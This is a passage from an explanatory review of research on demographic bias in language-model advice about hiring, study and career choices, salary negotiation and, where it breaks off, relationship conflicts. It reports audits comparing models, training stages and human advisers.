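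When the prompt didn't state a gender, post-training made the model more likely to write about a woman. Compared with the pre-trained model, the odds were 2.31 times as high after fine-tuning and 3.14 times as high at the end of post-training. If the pre-trained model had chosen a woman half the time, the final model would choose one about 76% of the time. The pre-trained model needed a differently worded prompt, which may account for part of the change. Stereotypes about which jobs women do persisted, and carpenters were still far less likely than secretaries to be women.

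### How post-training can overshoot

A model rewarded in post-training for avoiding unfairness to a group can overcorrect and favour that group. Most of the evidence comes from hiring tests, which may not predict how a model advises the same people. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), all 22 gender biases detected across six models favoured women. The researchers offer overcorrection as a hypothesis and note that a clean test would compare a model before and after post-training.

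*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared ten pairs of models before and after post-training. Across all the post-trained models in the study, women were selected 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates were selected 8% more often than otherwise identical White ones, and disabled candidates were selected 6% less often. In the matched pairs, post-training increased the advantage for women by 396%, the advantage for Black candidates by 413%, and the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%.

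Those percentages sound more dramatic than they are, because the pre-trained models barely responded to anything in the candidates' profiles, including their qualifications. Post-training also increased the weight on qualifications by 235% to 352%, so some of the larger gender and race effects may reflect models making more use of the whole prompt. This can't explain why the effects favour some groups and disadvantage another. For that, Wang and colleagues point to OLMo 3's safety training data, where text advocating equality for disabled people was 34% less common than equivalent text about gender.

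*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) also compared ten pairs of models on hiring, and found much less overshoot. Post-training raised callback rates by 1.1 percentage points for women and 1.5 for Black applicants, though a few unusual models accounted for much of both increases. In two of them, post-training nearly eliminated a penalty of about 7 points against Black applicants, which is correction rather than overshoot. Post-training more consistently disadvantaged applicants over 45, whose callback rate fell by 3.6 points relative to younger applicants. The results may differ from those of Wang and colleagues partly because Wang and colleagues stated race and gender, whereas Bone and colleagues signaled them through names, which often have weaker effects.

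A small experiment by Fang and colleagues shows more directly that correcting a bias can overshoot. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to ignore irrelevant details about the user. Before the training, its accuracy was 5.5 points higher for advantaged profiles, and afterwards it was 2.3 points higher for disadvantaged ones.

### System prompts and missing facts

A system prompt can change the advice without any change to the model. In the test by Hossain and colleagues described earlier, an instruction to follow gender stereotypes produced a large gap in wording. A developer is unlikely to write that instruction, but might well write "tailor your answer to the user". Hossain and colleagues didn't test whether such an instruction increases stereotyping. The problem can also occur without a system prompt. Neplenbroek and colleagues used none, and their models still inferred gender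 from hobbies.

Another possible cause is that when a user leaves out a relevant fact, the model can fill it in with what it associates with the user's group, which amounts to statistical discrimination. The résumé experiment is a clear case because the prompt gave no age or work history, so the model had to invent both. In the counselling audit, too, differences between groups shrank when descriptions included concrete figures.

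When Wang and colleagues removed candidates' work experience, post-trained models treated women, Black candidates and disabled candidates less favourably than when the experience was included. Comparing the matched pairs, they estimate that post-training introduced penalties of roughly 5% to 7% for missing experience. This matters for young users because a 17-year-old usually has little work history to report. However, the models were choosing between job candidates, so the test doesn't establish that a model would advise a teenager differently.

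### How researchers can identify the cause

**An audit of a model's answers cannot show what caused a difference between them.** If a chatbot suggests a lower salary to a woman than to a man, the training text may have linked women with less experience, post-training may have rewarded cautious advice to women, or a saved note may have described her as junior. The answer would look the same in each case, so researchers need access to the model's development or internal workings to tell these explanations apart.

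One approach is to run the same test on checkpoints from successive training stages. Bone and colleagues did this with OLMo and traced the increased bias against older applicants mainly to fine-tuning on example conversations. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) studied a preference for harmless options rather than demographic bias, but it shows how precise the method can be. The preference appeared in one OLMo model when developers trained it on comparisons between chat answers, but not in a sister model that went through the same stages with comparisons between reasoning traces. The data used at that stage therefore seem to have mattered more than the stage itself.

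Yahia and colleagues measured which sentences a model rates as probable and found that stereotypes stay fairly stable through post-training. Wang and colleagues measured which candidates a model picks and found large changes. These checkpoint studies can both be right, because a model can keep an association and learn to act on it differently.

Changing the training data gives stronger evidence about cause, because researchers can hold the rest of the training fixed. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models trained on different mixtures of text. Removing Reddit, a source that people associate with prejudice, brought gender scores closer to neutral on both of their tests but moved race scores in opposite directions. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) applies the same idea to post-training. It adds known amounts of gender bias to 400 pairs of hiring answers, then uses them to train the model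 that scores answers during this stage.

Researchers can also use probes to examine a model's internal representations, the patterns of numbers that encode what it has processed. Probes show what information is present, but not whether it affects the answer. In the Johns Hopkins study, when a request asked the model to "sign off as" someone, a probe could identify the gender of the name 72% of the time, but changing the name had virtually no effect on the replies.

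Activation patching copies internal values from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes. Yahia and colleagues scrambled the word that identified a group, which disrupted the model's preference for the stereotype. They then restored the preference by patching in values from the undisturbed run. Values from the pre-trained version restored it in the post-trained version almost as well as the post-trained version's own values did, and vice versa. This suggests that post-training left the representation of the stereotype largely intact, at least in models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

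Outsiders can do this work only when developers release the model itself, and they also need the training text to trace a bias to particular data. Most evidence about causes therefore comes from open models much smaller than those behind the most popular chatbots.

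## Advice on what to study and which occupation to choose

If models fill in missing facts with what they associate with a group, students should get more equal advice when they say more about themselves. The counselling audit by Adamczyk and colleagues tested this. They gave each of their 900 American school students 15 labels in turn: eight combinations of race and gender, four levels of family wealth, two immigrant backgrounds, and the control, "a student". Six models answered three questions about each student under each label.

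The descriptions covered ten situations, such as applying to college or being considered for a gifted programme. They came in nine levels of detail, from the label alone to grades, attendance and clubs.

### Class, race and missing information

Class made the most consistent difference. The table shows some of the larger gaps when the models were given only the label. Scores run from 1 to 4.

| Student | Decision | Difference from "a student" |
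|---|---|---|
| Low-income | plans after graduation | −0.59 |
| Affluent | plans after graduation | +0.39 |
| Low-income | college | −0.42 |
| Affluent | college | +0.47 |
| African American girl | college | +0.37 |
| Asian girl | college | +0.36 |
| Immigrant | gifted programme | −0.34 |

A difference of −0.59 is what you would get if 59 of every 100 answers moved down by one option.

The widest gap was in what the models predicted for students, which isn't quite the same as what they recommended. It came from three questions about the student's likely path (from service work to a professional career), potential and chance of success. Some of that gap may be statistical discrimination, since poorer students do reach professional careers less often on average. The gap on the college questions was nearly as wide, and one of those questions did call for a recommendation, ranging from going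 straight to work to applying to a good university.

Some of the results on race contradict the expected stereotype. African American girls scored well above the control for college, the opposite of what research on teachers would have predicted. Hispanic boys, however, scored 0.36 below the control for extracurricular activities and 0.28 below it for gifted programmes. Adamczyk and colleagues suspect that the higher scores come from overcorrection in training. That may be part of the explanation, but the vague, unflattering descriptions also raised scores for White students, which compensation for disadvantage alone wouldn't explain. The audit also provides little evidence about gender alone, because every label that mentioned gender also mentioned race.

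Only 14.7% of the combinations tested differed significantly from the control, but many of the tested combinations included grades, and the gaps in those were small. Concrete details reduced the gaps most for the class labels, whose average gap, ignoring direction, fell from 0.31 with no description to 0.08 with average grades and attendance. The gap for the racial labels fell from 0.15 to 0.06. A student who types "I'm from a low-income family, what should I do after school?" is therefore asking the kind of question that tends to get the most biased advice.

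More detail about a student didn't always reduce the bias, though. One question was whether a student's difficulties came from a lack of effort or from outside causes. When the description was vague but positive, the models blamed lack of effort more for immigrant and working-class students than for the control, by 0.25 and 0.23 points. When it gave average grades, they blamed lack of effort less for the same two groups, by 0.30 and 0.29 points, so the bias reversed but didn't shrink.

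The averages also hide large differences between models. For GPT-5.2, only one of the 14 groups, working-class students, differed significantly from the control. Grok 4.1 Fast had the widest class gap. When given average grades, DeepSeek Reasoner still scored labelled students 0.29 above the control, while the difference was close to zero for the other models.

### Subjects for girls and boys

Dai, Ma and Wu (2026) focus on gender in *LLMs Amplify Gendered Empathy Stereotypes and Influence Major and Career Recommendations*. They hypothesised that models associate women with empathy and therefore steer them towards subjects that involve caring for people.

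GPT-4o and DeepSeek-chat first rated 85 university subjects for the empathy each requires. The study then selected eight high-empathy subjects, including nursing, psychology and education, and eight low-empathy ones, including maths, physics and mining engineering. The two sets were about equally attractive overall, based on the models' own ratings of factors such as pay and job prospects. Both models then ranked the 16 subjects, in two languages, for a high school student who was male, female or of unstated gender and who gave no grades or interests. Running each combination of model, gender and language 100 times produced 1,200 rankings.

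Dai and colleagues calculated the odds ratios below from the rankings, comparing girls and boys with the student of unstated gender. A ratio above 1 means the models tended to rank those subjects higher for that gender.

| Language | Subjects | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | high empathy | 1.19 | 0.29 |
| English | low empathy | 0.75 | 2.86 |
| Chinese | high empathy | 2.70 | 0.52 |
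| Chinese | low empathy | 0.42 | 2.00 |

The models steered students by gender in both English and Chinese. In English, the boys' rankings differed most from those given to the control, a student of unstated gender. The girls' rankings were much like the control's, so an auditor who compared only those two would have found little difference. In Chinese, the girls' rankings differed more from the control's than the boys' did.

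Empathy can't fully explain why the models ranked fields differently for girls and boys. They rated nursing and clinical medicine equally for empathy, at 90 out of 100, but ranked nursing far higher for girls (odds ratio about 31) and medicine slightly higher for boys (odds ratio about 1.4). In a parallel test with 16 occupations, "nurse" also leaned heavily towards girls and "doctor" towards boys. These results seem to reflect the old stereotype about who becomes a doctor more than a judgement about who is caring.

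An odds ratio of 31 probably overstates the difference a student would notice, because it reflects how consistently the models treat girls and boys differently as well as by how much. If a model always ranked nursing fourth for girls and sixth for boys, the odds ratio would be infinite because the two sets of rankings never overlap, yet a boy would see nursing only two places lower than a girl would.

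Asking the models directly about gender would have missed much of this. They gave maths nearly equal ratings for its suitability for women and men (72.5 and 75 out of 100), but consistently ranked it higher for boys. They rated clinical medicine as more suitable for women than for men (88.75 against 82.5), but ranked it slightly higher for boys.

Steering also occurs when models can name any course. In *Where Should I Study?*, Shailya, Mishra and colleagues (2025) invented 360 final-year undergraduates who differed in gender, nationality and financial background. Each asked for three universities and Master's programmes where they had a good chance of acceptance. Three small open models, versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral with 7 to 8 billion parameters, answered each request ten times, producing more than 25,000 recommendations in total.

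The models steered men towards engineering and computer science, women towards social sciences and development studies, and transgender students towards gender studies and social work. Some of this persisted when the students added that they had a strong record in engineering, as women and transgender students still received many suggestions in social policy.

The effect was most obvious for transgender students. When the test gave only the student's gender, Mistral most often suggested computer science to both men and women, while Llama most often suggested computer science to men and data science to women. For transgender students, the most common suggestion was gender studies from two of the models and social work from the third. These models are much smaller and older than those behind today's popular chatbots, so the study is better evidence that this kind of steering happens than of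 how often students now encounter it.

### Family money and the choice of university

The models also suggested different universities to the same students depending on their finances. Shailya and colleagues scored each university from 0 to 1 according to its place in the QS world ranking, with 1 for the top university and 0 for any outside the first 1,200. Mistral's suggestions averaged 0.96 for students who described their background as high-class and 0.57 for those who described it as low-class. Those averages correspond to universities ranked about 44th and about 510th. Llama's scores were 0.90 and 0.79, a much smaller gap in the same direction.

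The students had asked where they were likely to get in, and a family's income is a poor guide to that. It is legitimate to consider money, since some students can't pay the fees at a famous university. But Shailya and colleagues point out that many institutions offer scholarships, and a student won't apply for one at a university the model never suggested. As in the counselling audit, missing information may partly explain the results. The basic request included no grades, so the models had to judge the chance of acceptance from gender, nationality and wealth.

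### Slants that reach every student

Depending on the model, between 52% and 80% of the suggestions were for universities in the United States and Britain, which have about 19% of the 1,503 universities in the ranking. When nationality was the only fact in the request, Llama most often suggested British universities to students from China, Nigeria, India, Cuba and the United States. In answer to the basic request, Gemma and Mistral recommended none of India's 46 ranked universities to anyone, and Llama recommended one.

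Comparing users with each other won't reveal a slant like this, so researchers need an external benchmark, such as the number of universities in each country. Even then, India's fair share is debatable, because the best-known universities are concentrated in a few countries and many students want to go abroad. But zero or one out of 46 is hard to defend, particularly when the student is Indian and has little money to pay for flights, a visa and overseas fees.

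Asking for regionally accessible universities helped only partly. The models favoured Western universities less, but the average reputation score of Llama's suggestions fell from 0.85 to 0.54. India and Brazil still scored zero on the researchers' measure of how well a model covers a country's universities.

Models also tend to favour artificial intelligence (AI) in their advice. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, 100 questions about the five best options in investment, study, careers or start-ups. None of the questions mentioned AI, but it appeared in 75% of the lists overall, 61% of those about careers and nearly all of those about study. When it appeared, it was usually first.

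The researchers call this prominence because nobody can say how often AI should appear on such a list. Their questions also encouraged it, since every one asked for the top or most promising current options. The researchers cite other work in which such phrasing made models recommend AI more often. A student who says she loves biology and wants to work outdoors may well get a different list.

Trabelsi and colleagues tested the models for bias using questions with known answers. They matched 1,002 American jobs that had AI-related titles with 1,002 other jobs with the same occupation, industry, state and pay level. The models overestimated the salaries of the AI jobs by 11.0% on average and those of the other jobs by 3.5%.

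The researchers then swapped the titles within pairs of matched jobs and left every other detail unchanged. An AI title raised the predicted salary by about 10%, but the AI jobs in those pairs paid only 2.7% more. For a job paying $60,000, the models would add roughly $6,100 for the title, when the true difference is about $1,600. The records come from employers seeking to hire foreign workers, so the jobs aren't typical of those that new graduates get.

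A third test asked the models how many degrees and other qualifications particular college programmes had awarded in a year. The models overestimated AI programmes by about 28% more than similar programmes in other areas of computing. Many of these programmes are very small, and in about a third of the records the true number was zero, so a large percentage can mean only a few graduates. However, all 11 models favoured AI in both the salary and the degree estimates.

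Trying another chatbot won't help a student avoid a slant that every model shares. A careers teacher who favours law sends a few extra pupils into it each year, but if millions of students hear that AI is the best thing to study, enough of them might follow the advice to make AI a worse choice, because they would all graduate into the same job market. This is speculation, since the study didn't look at what anyone chose. The questions also didn't include a gender, so it's unclear whether models recommend AI as strongly to girls as to boys. The rankings by Dai and colleagues give some reason to doubt that they do.

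### How human advisers compare

Biased advice from a chatbot matters less if it replaces advice from people who are just as biased. For *Stephen versus Stephanie?*, Lekfuangfu and Lordan (2026) asked English pupils aged 15 and 16 to advise an invented student of about their own age. Their 2023 working paper describes the experiment, which took place in 2018 with 307 pupils at two schools in Hertfordshire.

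Each pupil read about a student who was taking politics, economics and English, expected excellent results and wanted to be a lawyer. The student was called Stephen in some versions and Stephanie in others. The pupils had to recommend either corporate law, which the text said paid £100,000, or civil rights law, which it said paid £60,000 and offered the reward of helping people. They were 11 percentage points more likely to recommend corporate law to Stephen than to Stephanie. In giving their reasons, 61% of those advising Stephen mentioned things like money, compared with 44% of those advising Stephanie.

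The pupils then suggested a degree for a straight-A student called either John or Jennifer, who was taking maths, physics, economics and French. The degrees they suggested for John had a lower ratio of women to men than those they suggested for Jennifer, by about 0.2, where a ratio of 1 means equal numbers. The name affected girls and boys equally in both tasks.

Adults do something similar. *Informed Choices*, by Wasserman and Gallen, describes an experiment in which real college students contacted 10,000 working professionals for career information. The researchers randomly assigned each professional a message from a man or a woman. According to the working paper by Lordan and Lekfuangfu, the professionals focused more on work-life balance when the student was a woman. This is stronger evidence than the school experiment in one respect, because the professionals correctly believed they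 were helping a real person.

According to earlier research summarised by Adamczyk and colleagues, teachers tend to expect less of pupils from poorer families and ethnic minorities, even when their performance is the same. Teachers are also less likely to recommend demanding courses to poorer pupils, and they tend to expect more of Asian pupils in maths. The models in the counselling audit matched the pattern for class and for Asian students, but not for African American girls. This comparison relies on published findings about teachers, and no teachers read the 900 descriptions.

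The most direct comparison between models and people comes from another part of the empathy study, which tested a stereotype rather than advice. Dai and colleagues gave 12 one-line stories to six models and 626 Chinese and Western adults. Each story was about a person of unstated gender who, for example, gets upset when someone else cries, and both groups guessed whether the person was a man or a woman. The models were far more stereotyped, choosing a woman 91% of the time, compared with 55% for the people. Only the models were asked to rank university subjects, so the adults might still have shown bias there.

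None of these studies had models and people advise the same students, so they can't show which is more biased, even if their numbers are compared. If the pupils split roughly evenly between the two kinds of law, the 11-point gap between Stephen and Stephanie is equivalent to an odds ratio of about 1.6, far smaller than the 31 for nursing. But some of that difference must come from the task, because the pupils chose between two kinds of law for a student with good grades and a described family, while the models ranked 16 subjects given only a person's gender.

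The evidence suggests that models are likely to do relatively well when they know a student's grades. Teachers' lower expectations persist when pupils perform equally, whereas the models' class gap nearly disappeared once they were given average grades. A poorer student may well get fairer advice from GPT-5.2 than from some teachers if she describes her results in full, but she may get worse advice if she types a single line into a model with a wide class gap. Giving teachers and models the same descriptions and questions would be an easy way to compare them fairly.

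A good teacher who has known a pupil for three years already knows facts that a chatbot may have to guess, and can ask about any that are missing. Most pupils also hear from several adults with different prejudices, while classmates who use the same chatbot all get advice with the same slant.

Researchers also know less about how chatbots' advice affects students than about how teachers' expectations do. Adamczyk and colleagues cite research in which teachers' expectations influence the courses they recommend and their pupils' long-term results. The audits of chatbots record only the advice, but Hossain and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether a biased writing assistant affects the career plans that students write with it.

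## Advice on salary and job terms

Many people with a job offer use a chatbot to help decide what to ask for. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and the price of work* (2026) estimates that Americans sent ChatGPT nearly 3 million messages a day about pay in January and February 2026. About a quarter were only requests for a calculation, such as converting an hourly wage into a yearly one, but many others were questions about what a particular job pays.

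Models can answer some salary questions very accurately. When OpenAI told GPT-5.4 to look up the average American wage for an occupation in an official source, the model's answers were off by only 0.1% on average. But no official source lists the salary a particular person should request, because that depends partly on how ambitious to be. The model has to make a judgement, and its assumptions about the user can affect that judgement.

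### The Harvard and MIT audit

Born and colleagues at Harvard and MIT ran the most detailed audit of this kind of advice. In their first study, the user stated their gender, was 35 or 45, and worked as a marketing manager, an IT manager or a management consultant. The researchers based the requests on questions that experienced professionals had asked an AI negotiation coach. They included few details so that the models had plenty of freedom in what to suggest.

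Across 6,000 answers, the suggested salary averaged $2,408 higher for men, with a 95% interval from $2,097 to $2,720. Men got the higher figure in all six combinations of age and occupation.

The second study was preregistered and sent 20,000 requests to each of four models. This time only a first name and matching pronouns indicated gender. All four models suggested higher salaries for men, but the gap varied tenfold, so how much a woman would lose by following the advice would depend heavily on which chatbot she used. The gap was smallest for Llama 3.3 70B, at $1,594, and largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at $15,915. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell in between. The average gap was $5,820, but Born and colleagues put little weight on it because it depends on how the models are weighted.

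These gaps are averages, and individual answers overlap a great deal. The gap ranged from 0.14 to 0.56 standard deviations, depending on the model. If the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen answer to a woman would be higher than one to a man about 35% of the time for the model with the largest gap, and about 46% of the time for the model with the smallest.

The models also suggested a salary range to negotiate within, and all four gave women a narrower one. Claude's ranges had an average width of $60,596 for men and $53,704 for women, while GPT-5.4-mini's averaged $57,618 and $55,093. Born and colleagues interpret this as encouraging men to consider a wider set of outcomes. But part of the difference may come from the higher salaries suggested for men, because a range of plus or minus 15% is wider in dollars when the salary is higher.

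### Remote work for her, shares for him

Employers can find differences in salary relatively easily because they have everyone's pay on file. Other terms, such as remote work or severance packages, vary more from person to person and are harder to compare.

In the first study, the models suggested standard benefits such as health insurance about equally to women and men, but less standard terms differed much more. Advice to women contained 80% of mentions of childcare support and 69% of mentions of parental leave, while advice to men contained 89% of mentions of client engagement and 61% of mentions of company shares. These percentages don't show how often a term came up, so even a rarely mentioned term can show a large gap.

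The second study avoided that problem by having the models rank the same 25 terms for everyone. The table shows some of the largest differences. An odds ratio above 1 means the models tended to rank the term higher for women.

| Higher for women | Odds ratio | Higher for men | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote or hybrid work | 2.32 | Shares in the company (equity) | 0.61 |
| Parental leave | 2.26 | Help with relocation | 0.63 |
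| Flexible hours | 1.61 | Severance package | 0.73 |
| Reduced hours or part-time work | 1.48 | Salary increases | 0.75 |

For example, if remote work made the top five in 30% of the men's lists, an odds ratio of 2.32 would put it in the top five in about 50% of the women's. Dividing 1 by a ratio below 1 makes it comparable with the ratios above 1. The 0.61 for equity becomes 1.64, so the models linked remote work to women more strongly than they linked equity to men.

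Of the 25 terms, the models ranked 10 significantly higher for women and 14 significantly higher for men. Only wellness programmes showed no significant difference. With 80,000 rankings, however, even a tiny difference is statistically significant. Moving one term, such as remote work, up a woman's list also pushes another down. The sizes of the odds ratios are therefore more informative than the number of significant results.

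Born and colleagues then tested whether the differences followed traditional family roles. They asked 500 American adults to rate each term from −10 (strongly associated with a breadwinner) to +10 (strongly associated with a caregiver). For each term, they also calculated how much more importance the models gave it for men than for women. The rank correlation between the ratings and these differences was −0.71, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. The more strongly people associated a term with caregiving, the more importance the models tended to give it for women relative to men.

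The estimate is imprecise because it is based on only 25 terms, and its 95% interval runs from −0.86 to −0.45. It is still strong evidence that the differences follow a stereotype, since none of the requests mentioned children, a partner or a wish for flexibility. It doesn't show whether the stereotype matches what women and men want. The pattern can also harm men. An expectant father may need parental leave more than equity, but the models were less likely to put leave near the top of a man's list.

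### Earlier salary audits

The gap in suggested pay also appears in older models, though some earlier audits found a much smaller one. Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2024), in *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, sent 98,800 prompts to each of four versions of ChatGPT. In the prompts, the user was a recent graduate negotiating a starting salary at Google. All four versions suggested a higher salary to a user with the pronouns "he/him" than to one with "she/her", but the difference was only about $1,000, or 1%.

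Other changes affected the recommended salary far more. The newest version recommended over $20,000 more on average than the oldest, and GPT-4o recommended about $22,000 more when the graduate asked than when the employer did. At the time, ChatGPT switched users to an older model once they had used up their quota for a newer one. A graduate who couldn't afford a subscription might therefore have received a lower figure than one who could, whatever their gender.

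*Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) tested models from several companies and varied the user's ethnicity and migrant status as well as sex. The user was applying for a junior or senior job in Denver in one of five fields, and each model answered every version 30 times. Across four models, 111 of 400 comparisons between groups (27.8%) were statistically significant, whereas chance alone would produce about 20 at the usual threshold.

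Only 40 of the 400 comparisons were between women and men, so that percentage doesn't measure gender bias. GPT-4o Mini's suggested salaries for women and men differed significantly only for senior jobs in medicine. The models tended to suggest higher salaries to expatriates and lower ones to refugees, although both words describe people who have moved abroad. The researchers also combined the traits with the highest average suggestions into one persona and those with the lowest into another. The "male Asian expatriate" received significantly higher suggestions than the "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 tests.

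Models can also suggest lower pay for women even when they favour women in other ways. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) had seven older models play a hiring manager and assess identical CVs under different names or pronouns. The models were 14% more likely to hire women than men, and usually rated women as better qualified. Yet all except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less pay on average. With all industries combined, the gap was under three cents on the dollar for each model.

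### The $280,000 and $400,000 answers

In the best-known example of biased salary advice, ChatGPT told a woman to request $280,000 and an otherwise identical man to request $400,000. The example comes from The Next Web's *ChatGPT advises women to ask for lower salaries, study finds* (2025), an article about the study by Sorokovikova and colleagues. The article credits its two screenshots of the answers to Ivan Yamshchikov, one of the study's authors. The answers came from ChatGPT's o3 model, which isn't among the five models listed in the study. TechRadar's *Salary advice from AI low-balls women and minorities, says new report* later reported the two figures as if they were a result of the study.

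One pair of answers, one for a man and one for a woman, doesn't show that gender caused the difference in salary. If an unbiased model varies its answers, the man will get the higher salary about half the time. The gap can also be large by chance, especially for a title as vague as "specialist in medicine", which could describe a surgeon or someone with a much lower salary.

Birchtree's blog post *Another good study with questionable reporting on LLMs* describes entering the same prompt into o3 once for each sex and getting a higher salary figure for the woman. This is equally weak evidence in the other direction. The blogger then let the model explain its answer instead of giving only a number. The response noted that female doctors earn less than male ones and advised starting 5% to 10% above a high local salary to compensate. A single answer can't establish that explanations reduce the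 bias, but it suggests that audits which allow only a number may miss some of what a user would see.

### Are the models just predicting what people want?

Born and colleagues consider an objection to their interpretation. The models may simply have learned that women tend to care more about flexibility and men more about pay. Good advisers anticipate what their clients want, so advice that suits most women might seem helpful rather than biased.

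The researchers reply that this would still be statistical discrimination, because the user has said nothing about her own preferences. They add that preferences depend partly on circumstances, such as who usually looks after the children, and that a model could help keep those circumstances as they are.

This reply shows that an accurate average doesn't justify the advice on its own, but accuracy still affects how much harm the advice does. If nearly every woman wanted remote work and hardly any man did, ranking it higher for women would mislead few people. The objection therefore has to be tested separately for pay and for flexibility.

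Differences in preference are a weak justification for giving women and men different salary advice, because few people of either sex would choose a lower salary for the same job. *Screening Women Out?* (Jalal, 2026) analysed 29 million applications on Pakistan's largest job-search platform and found that women and men responded almost equally to higher pay when the advert stated it.

A better defence is that the models are predicting what women usually request, which is less than men request. *The Role of the Ask Gap in Gender Pay Inequality* (Roussille, 2024) studied over 110,000 candidates on Hired.com, an American recruitment site for engineers that requires everyone to state a desired salary. Women asked for 2.9% less than men with comparable CVs. In 2018, the site began pre-filling some candidates' answer with the median offer to similar people, which they could change. The gap disappeared,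 and women didn't receive fewer offers as a result.

Roussille concludes that the original gap most likely arose because women underestimated the market rate. This undermines the defence, because people ask a chatbot about salaries partly to correct that kind of mistake. A model that suggests lower salaries to women because women have asked for less will repeat the mistake.

Suggesting a lower figure may also protect the user, because employers sometimes penalise people for negotiating. In an experiment described in MIT Sloan's *Who benefits from negotiating?* (2026), over 1,100 human resources professionals considered a candidate less cooperative if he negotiated, and the penalty was larger if he seemed to come from a lower social class. Women may face a similar risk in some workplaces. However, Roussille found little sign of a penalty on Hired.com. In field experiments with over 3,100 American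 job seekers in technology, Cullen (2025) found that light encouragement led more people to negotiate and raised their pay, and that women responded more strongly than men. Both studies cover technology jobs, where employers may be more accustomed to negotiation than most. If a model lowers its suggestion to protect a user, it should tell her, so that she can decide whether to take the risk.

The objection is stronger for flexible hours. Wiswall and Zafar (2018), in *Preference for the Workplace, Investment in Human Capital, and Gender*, asked undergraduates at a selective university to choose between hypothetical jobs. On average, women were willing to give up more pay than men for flexibility and job security, and men were willing to give up more for faster growth in earnings. These preferences were related to the jobs the students had four years after graduating. According to *Salary,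 flexibility or career opportunity?*, a summary of several such experiments, women in Wiswall and Zafar's study would give up over 7% of their salary to work part-time, compared with just over 1% for men.

Many women don't fit this average, though. Other experiments in the same summary found that women considered part-time and full-time jobs equally attractive. In *Valuing Alternative Work Arrangements*, a field experiment with call-centre applicants, the great majority wouldn't accept lower pay in return for choosing their own hours.

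The preference for flexibility also seems to depend on whether people know what it costs them in pay. Jalal ran an experiment in Pakistan with 20,088 job adverts, in which some firms had to state the pay and others could choose whether to. Stating it raised women's applications to large firms by 95% and men's by 59%. Large firms tend to pay more and offer less flexibility. Women also became much less attracted to remote jobs. Born and colleagues cite this research as evidence that the gender difference shrinks when the long-term cost in pay is clear. This slightly overstates the finding, because the adverts showed only the salary on offer. The results may also differ in other countries. Still, they suggest that a chatbot that tells a woman to put remote work first should mention that she may earn less.

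The models may also exaggerate a real difference. In Jalal's survey, women were 7 percentage points more likely than men to prefer a remote job. If half of the men preferred one, the odds ratio would be about 1.3, much smaller than the 2.32 in the models' rankings. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different countries and tasks. But even people who defend advice based on averages would want it to match the size of the difference as well as its direction. A model could avoid guessing by asking the user what she wants from the job.

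### How a gap in starting pay grows

Percentage raises make a gap in starting pay grow in dollars. Suppose that a 35-year-old woman requests $2,408 less than a man in the same job, as the first study's average would suggest, and that the employer pays both of them what they request. They both stay until they are 65 and get a 3% raise every year. She earns $2,408 less in the first year and $2,480 less in the second, and the gap keeps growing by 3% a year. Over 30 years, the total is:

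total gap = $2,408 × (1.03³⁰ − 1) ÷ 0.03 ≈ $114,600

By the final year, she earns about $5,700 less than he does, but the gap hasn't grown as a percentage of salary. If prices also rise by 3% a year, the total is worth only about $72,000 in today's money. With the gaps from the second study, the total before adjusting for inflation would be about $76,000 for Llama and $757,000 for Claude.

The long-term effect of a gap in starting salary depends heavily on later raises. MIT Sloan calculates that a $6,450 gap between business school graduates who negotiated and those who didn't could add up to about $779,000 over 40 years with raises of 5% a year, or $258,000 with no raises.

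The least realistic assumption is probably that employers pay whatever people request. On Hired.com, the 2.9% gap in requested salaries shrank to 1.4% in final offers. If the gap in this example shrank by the same proportion, the total would fall from $114,600 to about $55,000. Changing jobs could reduce it further if the woman's new salary didn't depend on her old one, or increase it if she asked the same chatbot for advice each time. Born and colleagues didn't test whether anyone follows the advice.

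### First jobs

The Harvard and MIT audit used personas aged 35 and 45 in senior occupations, so its results may not apply to first jobs. The earlier audits included early-career jobs, but they tested only older models. In the audit by Geiger and colleagues, the gender gap for recent graduates was about 1%. In the study by Sorokovikova and colleagues, suggestions for junior jobs differed significantly by sex in two of the five fields for Claude 3.5 Haiku and in none for GPT-4o Mini.

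The effect could be larger or smaller for young people than for managers. Employers often have fixed salaries for new graduates and rarely offer them equity or a severance package, which leaves less for biased advice to change. But a graduate has no previous salary to compare with a model's suggestion, and the losses from a lower starting salary add up over more years.

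## Advice on relationships and personal conflicts

Researchers audit advice about personal conflicts, such as a quarrel with a girlfriend, by measuring how much a model blames the person asking and how much sympathy it offers, because this advice has no dollar figure to compare, as salary advice does. Most of these audits find that models treat women more gently than men who have done the same thing.

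### How GAMA-Bench works

*Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces GAMA-Bench, a set of 1,298 paired requests for testing how models respond to users who have behaved badly themselves.

The researchers chose a type of conflict, severity and tone for each scenario. Language models then wrote short accounts of misconduct, using placeholders for the people to hide their gender. Other models checked that each account was realistic, contained no gender clues and clearly described unreasonable behaviour. A model rewrote the accepted accounts as first-person posts by the wrongdoer, and experts removed the unconvincing ones.

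The researchers added gender only after that. In one pair, the narrator secretly listens to a partner's private recordings out of insecurity. One version begins "I am a woman" and mentions a boyfriend, and the other begins "I am a man" and mentions a girlfriend. In both, the narrator asks whether their reaction was reasonable.

The intimate conflicts cover control of money, invasion of privacy, emotional blackmail, minor violence and interference with a partner's career. The public ones involve people such as coworkers, strangers and other drivers.

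Ten models answered each version once, and Gemini 3 Pro judged the answers. It counted punitive words ("toxic", "unacceptable") and therapeutic ones ("insecure", "needs reassurance"), and rated how serious each answer made the problem sound from 1 to 5. It also estimated how much of the answer empathised with the narrator and how much lectured them, and assessed whether the answer blamed them entirely.

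### The same act, with different blame

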